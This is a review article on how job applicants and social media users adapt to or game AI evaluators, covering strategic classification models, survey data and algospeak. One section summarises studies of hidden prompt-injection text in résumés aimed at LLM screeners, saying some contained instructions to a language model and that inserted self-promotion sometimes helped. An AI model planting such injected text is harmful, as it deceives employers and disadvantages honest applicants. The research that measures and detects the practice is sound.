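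By contrast, Suen and Hung's *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* studied 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers and found that interviewees made up less when AI assisted the assessment. Their *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) found that real applicants' honest and deceptive tactics could each rise or fall, depending on the interface. Hung-Yue Suen also worked on *From Opacity to Transparency*, so disagreement between rival research groups doesn't explain the conflicting findings.

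The results might differ because of what people believe AI can detect. Applicants may feel freer to lie if they think AI can't recognize a lie, but more careful if they think it analyzes every facial movement. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) gives this idea some support. Participants had a stronger intention to fake with an AI interviewer, and their beliefs about whether AI or humans are better at spotting faking helped explain the difference. However, the study used a questionnaire to measure intentions, not actual lying in interviews. The AI's role may also matter, since in Suen and Hung's comparison it assisted human assessors rather than replacing them. Chance could have played a part too, because their study had only 144 pairs spread over four conditions.

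### Did the exaggeration pay?

In the main experiment of *From Opacity to Transparency*, the interview platform also scored interviewees with its own AI measure, called affinity. Those who thought an AI was judging them averaged 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for those with a human evaluator. The difference was barely statistically significant.

The invented stories can't have caused this directly. The platform calculates affinity from facial expressions, such as cheek movements and raised eyebrows, so a true story and a false one told with the same expressions would get the same score. Interviewees who expected an AI may have smiled more, as some job seekers on Reddit said they did. Anyone who also made up an achievement took a risk that didn't improve this score.

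Human evaluators who watched the interviews generally penalized people who embellished, according to the University of Georgia. When the researchers also showed them AI scores, the evaluators relied on the scores and gave less weight to their own judgment. Adding a human reviewer may therefore do little to catch exaggeration if the reviewer sees the software's score first. Reviewers may miss exaggeration even without a score, since Suen and Hung found that interviewers generally had trouble detecting deception, except for extensive faking in recorded interviews.

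### Gaming, emphasis or error?

The changes that Goergen and colleagues found are milder than inventing an accomplishment, which would be gaming the evaluator. Most people have both analytical and intuitive strengths, and an applicant who moves a real one up a list is choosing what to emphasize, much as she would in a cover letter. But the instructions asked for the order that described her most accurately, and that order is the same whether an algorithm or a person is judging. These adjustments therefore probably don't make the evaluator's estimate more accurate. In Study 3, AI assessment moved people further from their ordinary self-descriptions than human assessment did.

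The answers in Study 1 are harder to classify. One participant's answer, "I would figure things out logically", describes a plan, and she may have meant it. If she then approached the task more logically than she would have for a human evaluator, she would be adapting honestly by changing her conduct. Participants weren't given a task afterward, so we don't know whether any of them would have followed their plans.

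Captions are different again, because the caption is the work itself, so a longer and more detailed one changes what the employer receives. Pasting in text is gaming if the employer wants to find out who writes well, but a worker who gets help from ChatGPT may just be doing the job efficiently if the employer only wants good captions.

People can also adjust in the wrong direction. Almog and colleagues suspect that workers wrote shorter captions for humans because they expected humans to prefer concise ones, though the researchers didn't ask the workers what they believed. The graduate students who judged the captions rewarded length twice as strongly as ChatGPT did, so such a belief would have lowered the workers' scores from the human judges.

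The belief that AI rewards analysis could be just as wrong for some systems. According to the platform that produced the affinity scores, they measure traits such as compassion, politeness and cooperation, so an applicant who hides her warmth to impress this software is hurting her own chances. Systems like the one pymetrics sells compare applicants with an employer's current staff, so the most successful profile depends on the job. Applicants who act more cautiously because an AI is evaluating them might do worse if the people already in the role tend to take risks.

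AI graders can reward qualities that few people would call analytical. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team tested three leading AI systems on more than 750 student essays. The systems matched the human degree classification only about half the time and rewarded "style over substance". A student who stripped her essay down to bare logic for such a grader could lose marks, though essay grading is a poor guide to what hiring software rewards.

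Goergen and colleagues measured how people presented themselves, but not whether adapting to an AI helped them with an evaluator that employers use. Researchers could test this by having the same applicants answer once for an AI and once for a human, scoring both sets of answers with several commercial systems, and tracking the applicants' job performance. If the answers written for the AI scored higher but predicted performance less well, employers would be selecting people for their beliefs about AI. If the scores barely differed, applicants would be distorting their self-descriptions for little benefit.

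## When does a belief about the rules lead to gaming, and when to improvement?

Someone who describes herself as more analytical because an AI will assess her is acting on a belief that the AI gives analysis more weight than intuition. Strategic classification, the mathematical study of decision rules applied to people who change their features to pass, offers a way to work out how such a belief affects behavior. The same mistaken belief can lead one person to game the rule and another to give up, depending on the true rule, where each person starts and how difficult each change would be.

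### A score, a pass mark and a cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" sees the rule and may change the features that Jury measures, at a cost. If $x$ stands for her present features, $x'$ for her new ones and $c(x,x')$ for the cost of the change, she chooses the $x'$ that maximizes

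$$f(x')-c(x,x')$$

where $f$ is 1 if the rule accepts her and −1 if it rejects her. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection. She changes only if she can pass for less than 2, and then she picks the cheapest change that works.

Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because that number is highly correlated with success. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads. In a simple version, the children who would do well come from homes with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the school sets its pass mark at 100, families with only 50 books will buy another 50 and get in. If the school expects this and sets the mark at 150, only families who started with at least 100 can reach it. The school then selects the right children, but a family with 100 books has to buy 50 useless ones.

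Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A rule that accounted for gaming was more accurate than a standard one, even when the simulated spammers gamed only a little.

The game doesn't allow for honest adaptation, because Jury aims to classify people by their original features. If the employer accepted an applicant who learned SQL in order to pass, that would count as a mistake. The game also assumes that the applicant knows the rule exactly, so she can't act on a folk theory.

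### Acting on the wrong weights

*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) keeps most of this game but lets people respond to the weights they perceive. Suppose an employer's software scores experience and keywords from 0 to 100, gives experience a weight of 0.8 and keywords a weight of 0.2, and passes anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with 50 for experience and 60 for keywords scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52.

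If the cost of a change is the straight-line distance from her old features to her new ones, her cheapest route to the pass mark is

$$x'=x+\frac{t-w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights she believes in, $t$ is the pass mark, $w\cdot x$ is the score she thinks she has, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. She moves in the direction of the weights, just far enough to close the gap. (The first lemma in the paper, as printed, leaves out part of the scaling and would leave her at 58.6, but a later proof has the correct step.)

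With the true weights, the gap is 8 and the sum of squares is 0.68. She should add about 9.4 points of experience and 2.4 of keywords, which brings her to exactly 60.

Now suppose she has the weights reversed. She thinks her score is 58, so she adds 0.6 points of experience and 2.4 of keywords and expects to pass. Her true score rises to only 52.9. She has added as many keywords as the best plan required but almost none of the experience.

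Her mistake is even more damaging if each point of a feature takes a fixed amount of effort. The plan that takes the least effort then puts everything into the feature with the highest weight per unit of effort. If a point of either feature takes the same effort, she should add 10 points of experience and no keywords. With the weights reversed, she adds 2.5 points of keywords and no experience.

Knowing the true weights doesn't guarantee that she will improve, though. She could also close the gap of 8 with 40 points of keywords. If a point of experience takes five times as much effort as a point of keywords, she would need 50 units of effort to pass by gaining experience and 40 to pass by adding keywords. An applicant who knew the weights would choose the keywords, and she would be gaming if she didn't have the skills they describe. A false belief about the weights matters most when gaining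 experience is the easier way to pass and the applicant doesn't realize it.

### Six wrong responses to one false belief

Ebrahimi and colleagues identify six groups of people who respond differently from someone who knows the rule. The six applicants below all believe the weights are the reverse of what they are, and none can change by a distance of more than 10.

| Experience, keywords | True score | Score she believes | What she does | Result |
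|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70 | 54 | 66 | Nothing, as she thinks she has passed | Fails, but could have passed |
| 60, 45 | 57 | 48 | Gives up, as the mark looks out of reach | Fails, but a change of 3.6 was enough |
| 40, 60 | 44 | 56 | Changes by 4.9 | Fails, and could not have passed |
| 50, 60 | 52 | 58 | Changes by 2.4 | Fails with 52.9 |
| 60, 55 | 59 | 56 | Changes by 4.9 | Passes with 60.9, but a change of 1.2 was enough |
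| 65, 50 | 62 | 53 | Changes by 8.5 | Passes, but needed no change |

The applicant who gives up is closer to passing than most others who fail. She was able and willing to make the small change she needed, but she didn't know about it.

The last two applicants pass after working mainly on their keywords. Both have reason to think their theory was right, but one of them would have passed without doing anything. If they give advice, they will recommend working on keywords.

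People who underestimate how far they are from the pass mark generally put too little effort into the features they underrate, while those who overestimate the distance put too much into the features they overrate.

### Why the employer can lose too

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an employer can be worse off when applicants misunderstand its rule. Confused applicants are worse at gaming the rule, but the confusion also affects qualified applicants.

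Suppose 100 applicants fail because they misjudge the weights, and would have passed if they had known them. If 70 are qualified and 30 are not, the employer loses 70 good hires and avoids 30 bad ones. If a bad hire costs as much as a good one earns, the employer is worse off. If a bad hire costs three times as much, the employer is better off, because avoiding 30 bad hires saves as much as 90 good ones would earn.

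The researchers simulated both outcomes by keeping the employer's rule fixed and using two populations that differed only in the average features of the qualified people. False beliefs hurt the employer in one population and helped it in the other. In a third simulation, the employer knew about the false beliefs and chose its best rule given those beliefs, but still did worse than it would have with well-informed applicants. Qualified applicants did better overall in that simulation, partly because the new rule accepted some of them without any effort on their part.

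An employer can also overreact to gaming. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tests decision rules on simulated populations that respond perfectly, imperfectly or in a mixture of the two. It counts false rejections by an overly defensive rule separately from false acceptances by a weak one. The school with a pass mark of 150 makes a false rejection whenever a family with 120 books doesn't think of buying more.

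### Do people misjudge weights they can see?

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people respond to the weights they are given. In September 2024, they recruited 100 people through Prolific, with education and gender quotas matching the US population. Participants advised a relative on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application that an AI would assess. A bar chart accurately showed them how much each part counted.

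The researchers randomly assigned participants to work on either two parts (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (those plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile). They also randomly varied whether the parts counted about equally or very unequally. In every version, the first four hours on a part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

| Parts and weights | Participants | Chose the best plan |
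|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal | 24 | 1 |

With two unequal parts, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, each of the first four hours on the résumé adds 4 points to the final score and each of the next four adds 2. An hour on the cover letter adds 1, which is still more than the 0.8 from a ninth hour on the résumé. On average, participants spent about two hours too few on the résumé. With four unequal parts, they spent about four hours too few on the interview, which counted most. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile that would have been better spent on other parts.

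Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret this as misperception. Decision researchers have long found that people treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. Most participants behaved as if they did the same with weights. Someone who moves to the cover letter after four hours on the résumé gives up 2.5 résumé points for 5 cover letter points, which makes sense only if she thinks the résumé counts for less than two-thirds of the score.

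But the researchers inferred these beliefs from how people spent the hours, and there are other explanations. Some participants may have read the chart correctly but miscalculated, since the best plan requires comparing returns that fall in steps. Others may just dislike neglecting any part of an application, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Even when the parts counted about equally, everyone who chose badly spent too long on the résumé, which started with a lower score than the cover letter.

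The mistakes were common but did not always have a large effect. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best plan adds 26 points, and the average plan would have added about 24. A loss of that size matters most to people near a pass mark. If the applicant who started on 52 thought experience counted for two-thirds and keywords for one-third, she would add 8 points of experience and 4 of keywords, reach 59.2 and fail.

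The study had about 25 people in each group and a task that gave them no way to cheat, so it can't show whether misjudging the weights makes people dishonest. It does suggest that publishing a rule won't be enough to make people respond to it accurately, especially if the rule has many parts.

### When a rule can make honest work pay

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish effort that an evaluator wants from effort that it doesn't. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

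Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark. But a student who wants to match an hour of studying by dishonest means needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore find weights that make studying the best use of time. The general condition is

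$$\frac{\text{test points from studying}}{\text{test points from cheating}}+\frac{\text{homework points from studying}}{\text{homework points from copying}}\ \ge\ 1$$

with all points measured per hour. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8. A student could then replace an hour of studying with 48 minutes of dishonesty, and no weights would make her only study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that the teacher doesn't need a complicated formula. If any rule under which better marks never hurt can get students to put all their effort into studying, a weighted sum of the marks can do it too.

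An employer could use the same idea by combining a résumé score with a practical test. An applicant can improve both results by learning SQL, but only the résumé score by pasting "SQL" into the résumé.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that students respond perfectly to the rule, and leave people with biases to later research. Their example shows what a false belief can do, though. If a student has ten hours and each hour adds as much as the last, her grade is:

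| How she spends ten hours | Grade if the test counts 50% | Grade if the test counts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating on the test | 15 | 24 |
| Copying homework | 15 | 6 |

Suppose the test really counts for 50% of the grade. A student who knows this will study, but one who believes it counts for 80% will cheat, expecting a grade of 24, and get 15. The teacher chose a rule that rewards honest work, but cheating looks better to any student who believes the test counts for more than two-thirds.

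An applicant can make this mistake if she thinks résumé software rejects most people before anyone sees their test results. She then believes the résumé counts for nearly everything, so listing SQL without learning it seems to get her the same result as learning it, but faster.

A false belief can also keep people honest. If the test counts for 80% but a student thinks it counts for 50%, she will study, learn the material and get 20, when she could have cheated and got 24. Telling her the true weights would give her a reason to cheat, so the teacher should change the weights before explaining them.

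The calculation shows which choice looks better under a given belief, but people don't always make that choice. It leaves out conscience and the risk of getting caught, either of which could stop a student from cheating when cheating appears worthwhile.

### What people do when they are unsure

The student who cheated was certain about a false weight. Many people only have a rough idea of the weights, and Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, studied what they would do. In their model a person has a best guess about how much each feature helps, and some uncertainty around it. She looks for the cheapest effort that makes her, say, 90% sure of passing. If her uncertainties about different features are unrelated, the effort she puts into feature $i$ is

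$$e_i=\frac{\lambda\,\mu_i}{k_1+k_2\,\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ is how much she expects the feature to help, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that estimate, and $\lambda$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive numbers that depend on her whole situation. She does more of what she expects to help and less of what she is unsure about. If she is surer about keywords than about the value of a six-month course, she will lean toward keywords even if she expects both to help equally.

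Efthymiou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated patients who want a doctor's model to rate their risk of heart disease as low. The doctor wants patients to eat better, exercise more, and smoke and drink less, but the model measures only conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Patients who understand the model well still usually put more than half of their effort into improving their habits, because one habit affects several conditions at once. As they become less sure of the model's weights, they shift toward treating a single condition, because a habit's effect on the rating depends on several uncertain weights.

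Uncertainty can also put real skills at a disadvantage in hiring. Knowing SQL might help an applicant with the résumé, the test and the interview, but if she doesn't know how much each of these counts, she may prefer a trick with one effect she feels sure of. If she is uncertain mainly about the tricks, she favors the skill instead. An employer could therefore encourage honest effort by being clear about what it values and vague about how it treats surface features such as wording.

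Someone who knows too little about the rule can't become 90% sure of passing, however much effort she makes. Giving up can then be reasonable, even if she would work hard if she knew what to work on.

### What secrecy costs the evaluator

Many firms hide their rules to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people infer a hidden rule slightly wrong. They define the "price of opacity" as the evaluator's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

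If the school keeps its pass mark of 150 books secret and families think it is 149, everyone who started with between 100 and 148 books will buy just enough to reach 149. They will all fail by one book, and so will the families who already had 149. If families think the mark is 151, only those with exactly 100 books give up, and the rest of the qualified families pass. Overestimating the mark by one book has hardly any effect, but underestimating it by one ruins the rule because people stop as soon as they think they have done enough.

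Ghalme and colleagues also found that keeping a rule secret always makes it less accurate if secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the public rule would misjudge. Suppose the public rule would misjudge 5% of people, and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. When secrecy changes fewer outcomes than the threshold, it may help or hurt accuracy, and in some of their experiments it helped.

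They then simulated how borrowers would respond to a hidden lending rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When each borrower could learn from only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each borrower could learn from 4,096 results, far more than any real borrower would have.

Many of these errors harmed qualified borrowers. Among those whom the lender would have approved under a public rule, roughly half were wrongly refused when they had little information. Prosper also recorded social connections between its users, so the researchers could simulate what individuals would learn from their contacts. In one simulated case, a borrower would have got a loan without changing anything, but the lender had refused almost everyone she knew. She wrongly concluded that she had to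 change, and was refused because she did. Another borrower could have qualified by making a worthwhile change, but she had few contacts, thought the standard was out of reach and did nothing.

The lender in these simulations set its rule as if borrowers knew what it was. A lender that knew what borrowers believed could do better, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that such a lender could learn a rule suited to how borrowers actually respond. In practice, the lender would have to study borrowers' folk theories of the rule.

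A firm can also reveal part of its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, consider an employer that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at both face little risk. Those who know only one topic have to learn the other to be safe, which may be too much work. In simulations and proofs, the right amount of ambiguity can make a rule more accurate than full disclosure or full secrecy.

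This relies on applicants preparing for the worst case. People who form a theory about which topic will come up, perhaps from a post by last year's successful candidate, may prepare only for that topic. The employer would then be selecting partly for lucky guesses. Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated all of the applicants' behavior, so their experiments can't show how often this would happen. Hikri and Rosenfeld also show that adding rules to the set of possible rules can never reduce the effort qualified people need to guarantee a pass, and may increase it.

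### Learning the rule from different friends

People who infer a rule from their friends can learn only about features that vary among those friends. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) modeled two groups who learn a lender's hidden rule this way and then change only the features they understand. In the model, a change can raise a person's true quality, and the lender wants to maximize total improvement.

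Such a lender may not want to weight features by how much they matter. In one example, two features each matter twice as much as a third. Each group understands only one of the two important features, but both groups understand the third. The best rule weights all three equally and produces about 4% more improvement than the accurate weights, because both groups respond to the third feature.

A rule that is best for the population as a whole can still make one group worse. Suppose repayment depends on savings, and a lender gives higher scores to people with fewer credit cards. In one group, people who close cards stop overspending and save more. In the other, people rely on cards to get from one payday to the next, so closing them drains their savings. If people in the second group can see only that fewer cards means a higher score, they will close their cards and become less able to repay,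 even though they understand the rule correctly and aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that unequal information can't cause this harm by itself. The groups must also differ in how hard they find some changes relative to others. If both groups find each change equally hard, or one finds every change harder by the same factor, neither group gets worse, though one may improve much more than the other.

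The researchers tested this on credit records from Taiwan and on census data, treating people of similar age, education or background as groups of friends. Every group improved when costs were equal. In the Taiwanese data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 on the model's scale between younger and older people, but only 0.05 between people with more and less education. Some groups got worse when the researchers made the costs unequal. Because the friendships and responses were assumed, we can't infer the size of the gaps among real borrowers. But the results show that two equally honest and hardworking people can get different results from the same rule because they know different people.

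## How often do people game evaluators in practice, and what else do they do?

The best evidence of how often people game an evaluator comes from résumés, because one kind of gaming, hiding text that software can read but human readers can't see, leaves a trace in the file. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for such text in 196,682 résumés from the hiring software company hireEZ. They found text apparently hidden to influence screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%.

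More than 90% of these résumés contained only hidden data, such as a list of skills or a copy of the job requirements. The others contained instructions to a language model. By the researchers' percentages, roughly 140 résumés had such instructions, or one in 1,400.

### An old trick that peaked in 2024

In the older of the study's two collections, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text in each half-year from late 2019 to the end of 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

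ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so applicants were hiding keywords before most of them had heard of language models. In the early cases, they mostly hid skills, experience and text from job adverts, which could influence a keyword search or an ordinary matching program. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about tricking chatbots caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants then grew more cautious as employers became aware of the practice, but they didn't test either explanation.

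In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's announcement of the study, Kingery (2026) reports that cases of hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the share of résumés with hidden text in the newer collection fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. Both can be true if hireEZ was handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end.

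The differences between groups were small. In the newer collection, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. People with doctorates had about half those rates, but that figure is based on seven cases. Résumés from Asia and Europe had somewhat higher rates than those from North America. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest rate.

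### How good is the 1% figure?

The researchers used a program that finds text people can't see and then uses a language model to classify whether it looks like an attempt to influence screening. They compared it with a second program on 62,029 of the newer résumés and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 86% of the résumés the first program flagged did contain such an attempt. The false alarms included decorative text and fragments left by document-conversion software.

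Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the program misses some cases, but removing the false alarms would lower it to about 0.9%. The missed cases are harder to estimate. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both programs had cleared and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the cleared résumés, or some 1,800, twice as many as the two programs flagged. The real share could therefore be as high as 4%.

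Some of the cases may not be gaming. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. The researchers also didn't check whether applicants had the skills they hid in the text. An applicant who knows SQL and hides the word may help the software judge her correctly, though she is keeping something from the recruiter. The study also doesn't count visible gaming, such as a false job title.

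The study can't show whether hidden text works, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test the trick on working systems, for ethical reasons. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments with two language models. Inserted self-promotion generally helped an applicant while few others used it and stopped helping once most did, so a belief that the trick works can become false as more applicants use it.

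Applicants' own results are much weaker evidence. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times story, describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications, then six from about 30 with hidden text. If the text had no effect, about one in 200 such applicants would still get a split at least this favorable by luck, and those applicants are the most likely to talk about their results. But Natalie Park, a recruiter in the same story, rejects anyone she catches hiding text, which happens almost every week.

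### Why surveys give much higher numbers

Greenhouse, another hiring software company, found that 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters (Paoli, 2025, *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*). Over half of the others were considering it. Yet Greenhouse estimated that only 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025 contained such a trick, according to The Star.

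The survey's 41% is a share of people, while the 1% is a share of résumés. Someone who tried hidden text once would count as a user in the survey even if her next 40 applications were ordinary. If everyone sends the same number of applications, the two figures match only if users hide text in about one of every 41 résumés they send. People who thought the trick worked would surely use it more often than that.

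Some people probably misunderstood the question. An applicant who asked ChatGPT to add keywords to her résumé might well say she had used a hidden prompt to get past the software. In the survey, applicants in IT were the most likely to say they had used hidden text, at 65%. In the hireEZ résumés, the rate for technology was close to the average, at about 1.3% in the newer collection.

The staffing firm ManpowerGroup reports a higher measured rate than Zhang and colleagues, finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The firm may attract different applicants, or it may count harmless leftover text that Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude. Even 10% is a quarter of the share of people who say they have hidden text in a résumé.

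Greenhouse also found that 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively. This is weak support for the 41%, because it is compatible with very little cheating. If 1% of applicants cheated, a manager who could spot every case would have a 65% chance of finding at least one among 105 applications.

Other surveys asked about different kinds of conduct. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* (2025) reports a Greenhouse survey of 2,200 job seekers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. *2 in 3 Job Seekers Claim They've Been Rejected by AI* (2026), a blog post by the résumé-check company Past the Bots, reports a survey by Huntr, which makes job search tools. The job board iHire surveyed 1,421 job seekers in July 2025.

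| Who ran the survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | They had used hidden text | 41% |
| Greenhouse | They embellish their qualifications | 47% |
| Greenhouse | They use AI to make fake work samples | 28% |
| Huntr | They would use AI to exaggerate or misrepresent parts of a résumé if it helped them get an interview | 42% |
| iHire | They had used AI to write or customize a résumé or cover letter | 29% |

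All three companies sell something to employers or job seekers, and reports of widespread cheating can help sell tools for catching it. The questions also measure different things. Huntr's figure is about what people would do, and someone willing to exaggerate may never do it. iHire's figure includes people who used AI to describe their experience accurately. Greenhouse also found that 74% of US job seekers personally use AI, but that doesn't measure how many of them are dishonest.

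The surveys probably overstate how common hidden text is. Ordinary exaggeration may be common, as they report, but nobody has tested this by checking the visible claims in 200,000 résumés.

### Writing in code

Social media users also write in algospeak, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian" or "unalive" for "kill", hoping that a filter won't recognize the word. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* presents interviews with creators about why they do it.

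Many creators who use coded language don't think they are breaking any rule. They expect TikTok to remove acceptable posts by mistake, often because it has happened to them. Sex educators describe losing harmless diagrams while more explicit videos stay up. The software may also treat the word "harassment" in a video about surviving sexual assault as an act of harassment.

Whether coded spelling is gaming depends on what it hides. A drug dealer who uses a code word wants the filter to miss a post that breaks the rules. A teacher who writes "seggs" in a video about contraception may be keeping the filter from wrongly flagging it, if the platform's rules allow the video. In that case her spelling is honest adaptation, by the same test as for a reworded résumé, because it leads to a more accurate decision. The caption "fake body" on a video of someone in a swimsuit is harder to classify, because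 it is false but meant to stop the software from mistaking the video for nudity.

Creators disagree about which words need a disguise. Some write a code for "abortion", while others use the word openly without trouble. A creator who disguises a word that no filter looks for gains nothing and makes her video harder to find. Codes that work may not last. "The platform learns," said Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. People then have to invent new codes.

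Creators can hold these theories without having had a bad experience themselves. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14% suspected that it had suppressed something. Roughly half of those who suspected suppression had never had a post removed. Nonbinary users believed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, although none reported losing such a post. They could have formed this belief from other people's stories, or from how people treat them elsewhere. Only 24 nonbinary people took part in the survey.

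### Referrals, more applications and giving up

Applicants can avoid the software by finding someone inside the company to refer them. In iHire's survey, 71.3% of employers said they regularly rely on referrals from their staff. Referrals were one of the few things linked to job offers among the Philadelphia students, though the link is weak evidence that referrals led to the offers. Seeking a referral requires no deception, but it isn't an option for applicants who know nobody at the company.

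Many others apply more. Nearly half of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey were sending more applications than the year before. Paddy Lambros, who runs an AI career service, told Paoli that people who expect nobody to read their applications have little reason not to send them out in bulk with AI. But the extra applications make that belief more accurate. A recruiter who has time to read 200 applications will read half of them if 400 arrive, but only one in eight if 1,600 arrive.

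Some applicants leave out true information. Sandle (2026) reports in *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* that candidates use AI to remove signs of age and seniority because they fear human judgment as much as automated screening. An applicant who deletes her graduation year may get a more accurate assessment if the evaluator would have held her age against her. If she also deletes her ten years as a director, the employer loses evidence of her ability, and she may miss out on a job that required that experience.

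Other people drop out partway. A Greenhouse survey of about 1,200 US workers found that 38% had abandoned a hiring process that involved an AI interview, and another 12% said they would (*Greenhouse Survey Reveals 64% of Job Seekers Have AI Interviews*). Some may just have disliked talking to a machine, without holding any false theory about how it scored them. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that 34% came away thinking worse of the employer and 38% thinking better of it.

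People who are put off applying by an AI interview are the hardest to count, because employers have no record of them. A survey of job seekers will also miss anyone who has stopped looking.

Few ordinary users seem to leave social media over moderation. About 3% of the people in the British TikTok survey had stopped using the app, and only one of them gave too much moderation as a reason. More than half of those who had left said the videos no longer entertained them. But most participants posted three times a month or less, so they had little to lose from a suppressed video. People who earn money from their videos lose income when one is suppressed. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* describes creators who may have to start again with a new account or leave the platform.

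### Who bears the costs?

Other people's hidden text can hurt honest applicants if an employer trusts its detector too much. About one in seven of the résumés that Zhang's program flagged were false alarms. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged résumé would turn away those applicants because of a watermark or a decorative heading. Barach (2026) warns in *ResumeShield* that such errors are unlikely to affect all applicants equally, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to them. He recommends having a person review flagged résumés.

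On social media, the people who most expect wrongful removal do most of the extra work. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who calls coded spelling "linguistic self-censorship", told the University of Illinois that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects already marginalized people. In the British survey, disabled users were more likely than others to report both removal and suppression, even among people who had posted on topics from the survey's list of sensitive ones. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that creators go unpaid when an algorithm suppresses their work by mistake.

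The linguist Erica Brozovsky, who presents a language series for PBS, describes a worry that words chosen to suit algorithms may also hurt audiences by being harder to understand. For example, a teenager searching for advice about sex may not know to type "seggs".

### Do false beliefs cause the gaming?

Pangram Labs' *The bot applicant* attributes keyword-packed AI résumés to a "misconception" that applicant tracking systems will prioritize them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a similar explanation from the résumé company TopResume: applicants use AI because they believe algorithms are screening them. But applicants might also cheat because they badly need the job, or because they think the process is unfair and feel entitled to fight back.

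The surveys do little to separate these explanations. Huntr found that 66% of job seekers believed AI had rejected them at least once, and that 42% would use AI to exaggerate. Past the Bots presents the belief as the reason people would exaggerate, but these two figures don't show whether the two are related. The share of people who both hold the belief and would exaggerate could be anywhere from 8% to 42%, and would be about 28% if the two were unrelated.

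High stakes could easily explain ordinary exaggeration, which people also use on human recruiters. Recruiting Headlines' *Job Market Challenges* reports that 66% of US candidates felt intense pressure in the job market. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pressure also explains why entry-level and executive applicants hide text more often than managers do. But they didn't measure pressure, and job level is a poor indicator of how badly someone needs work.

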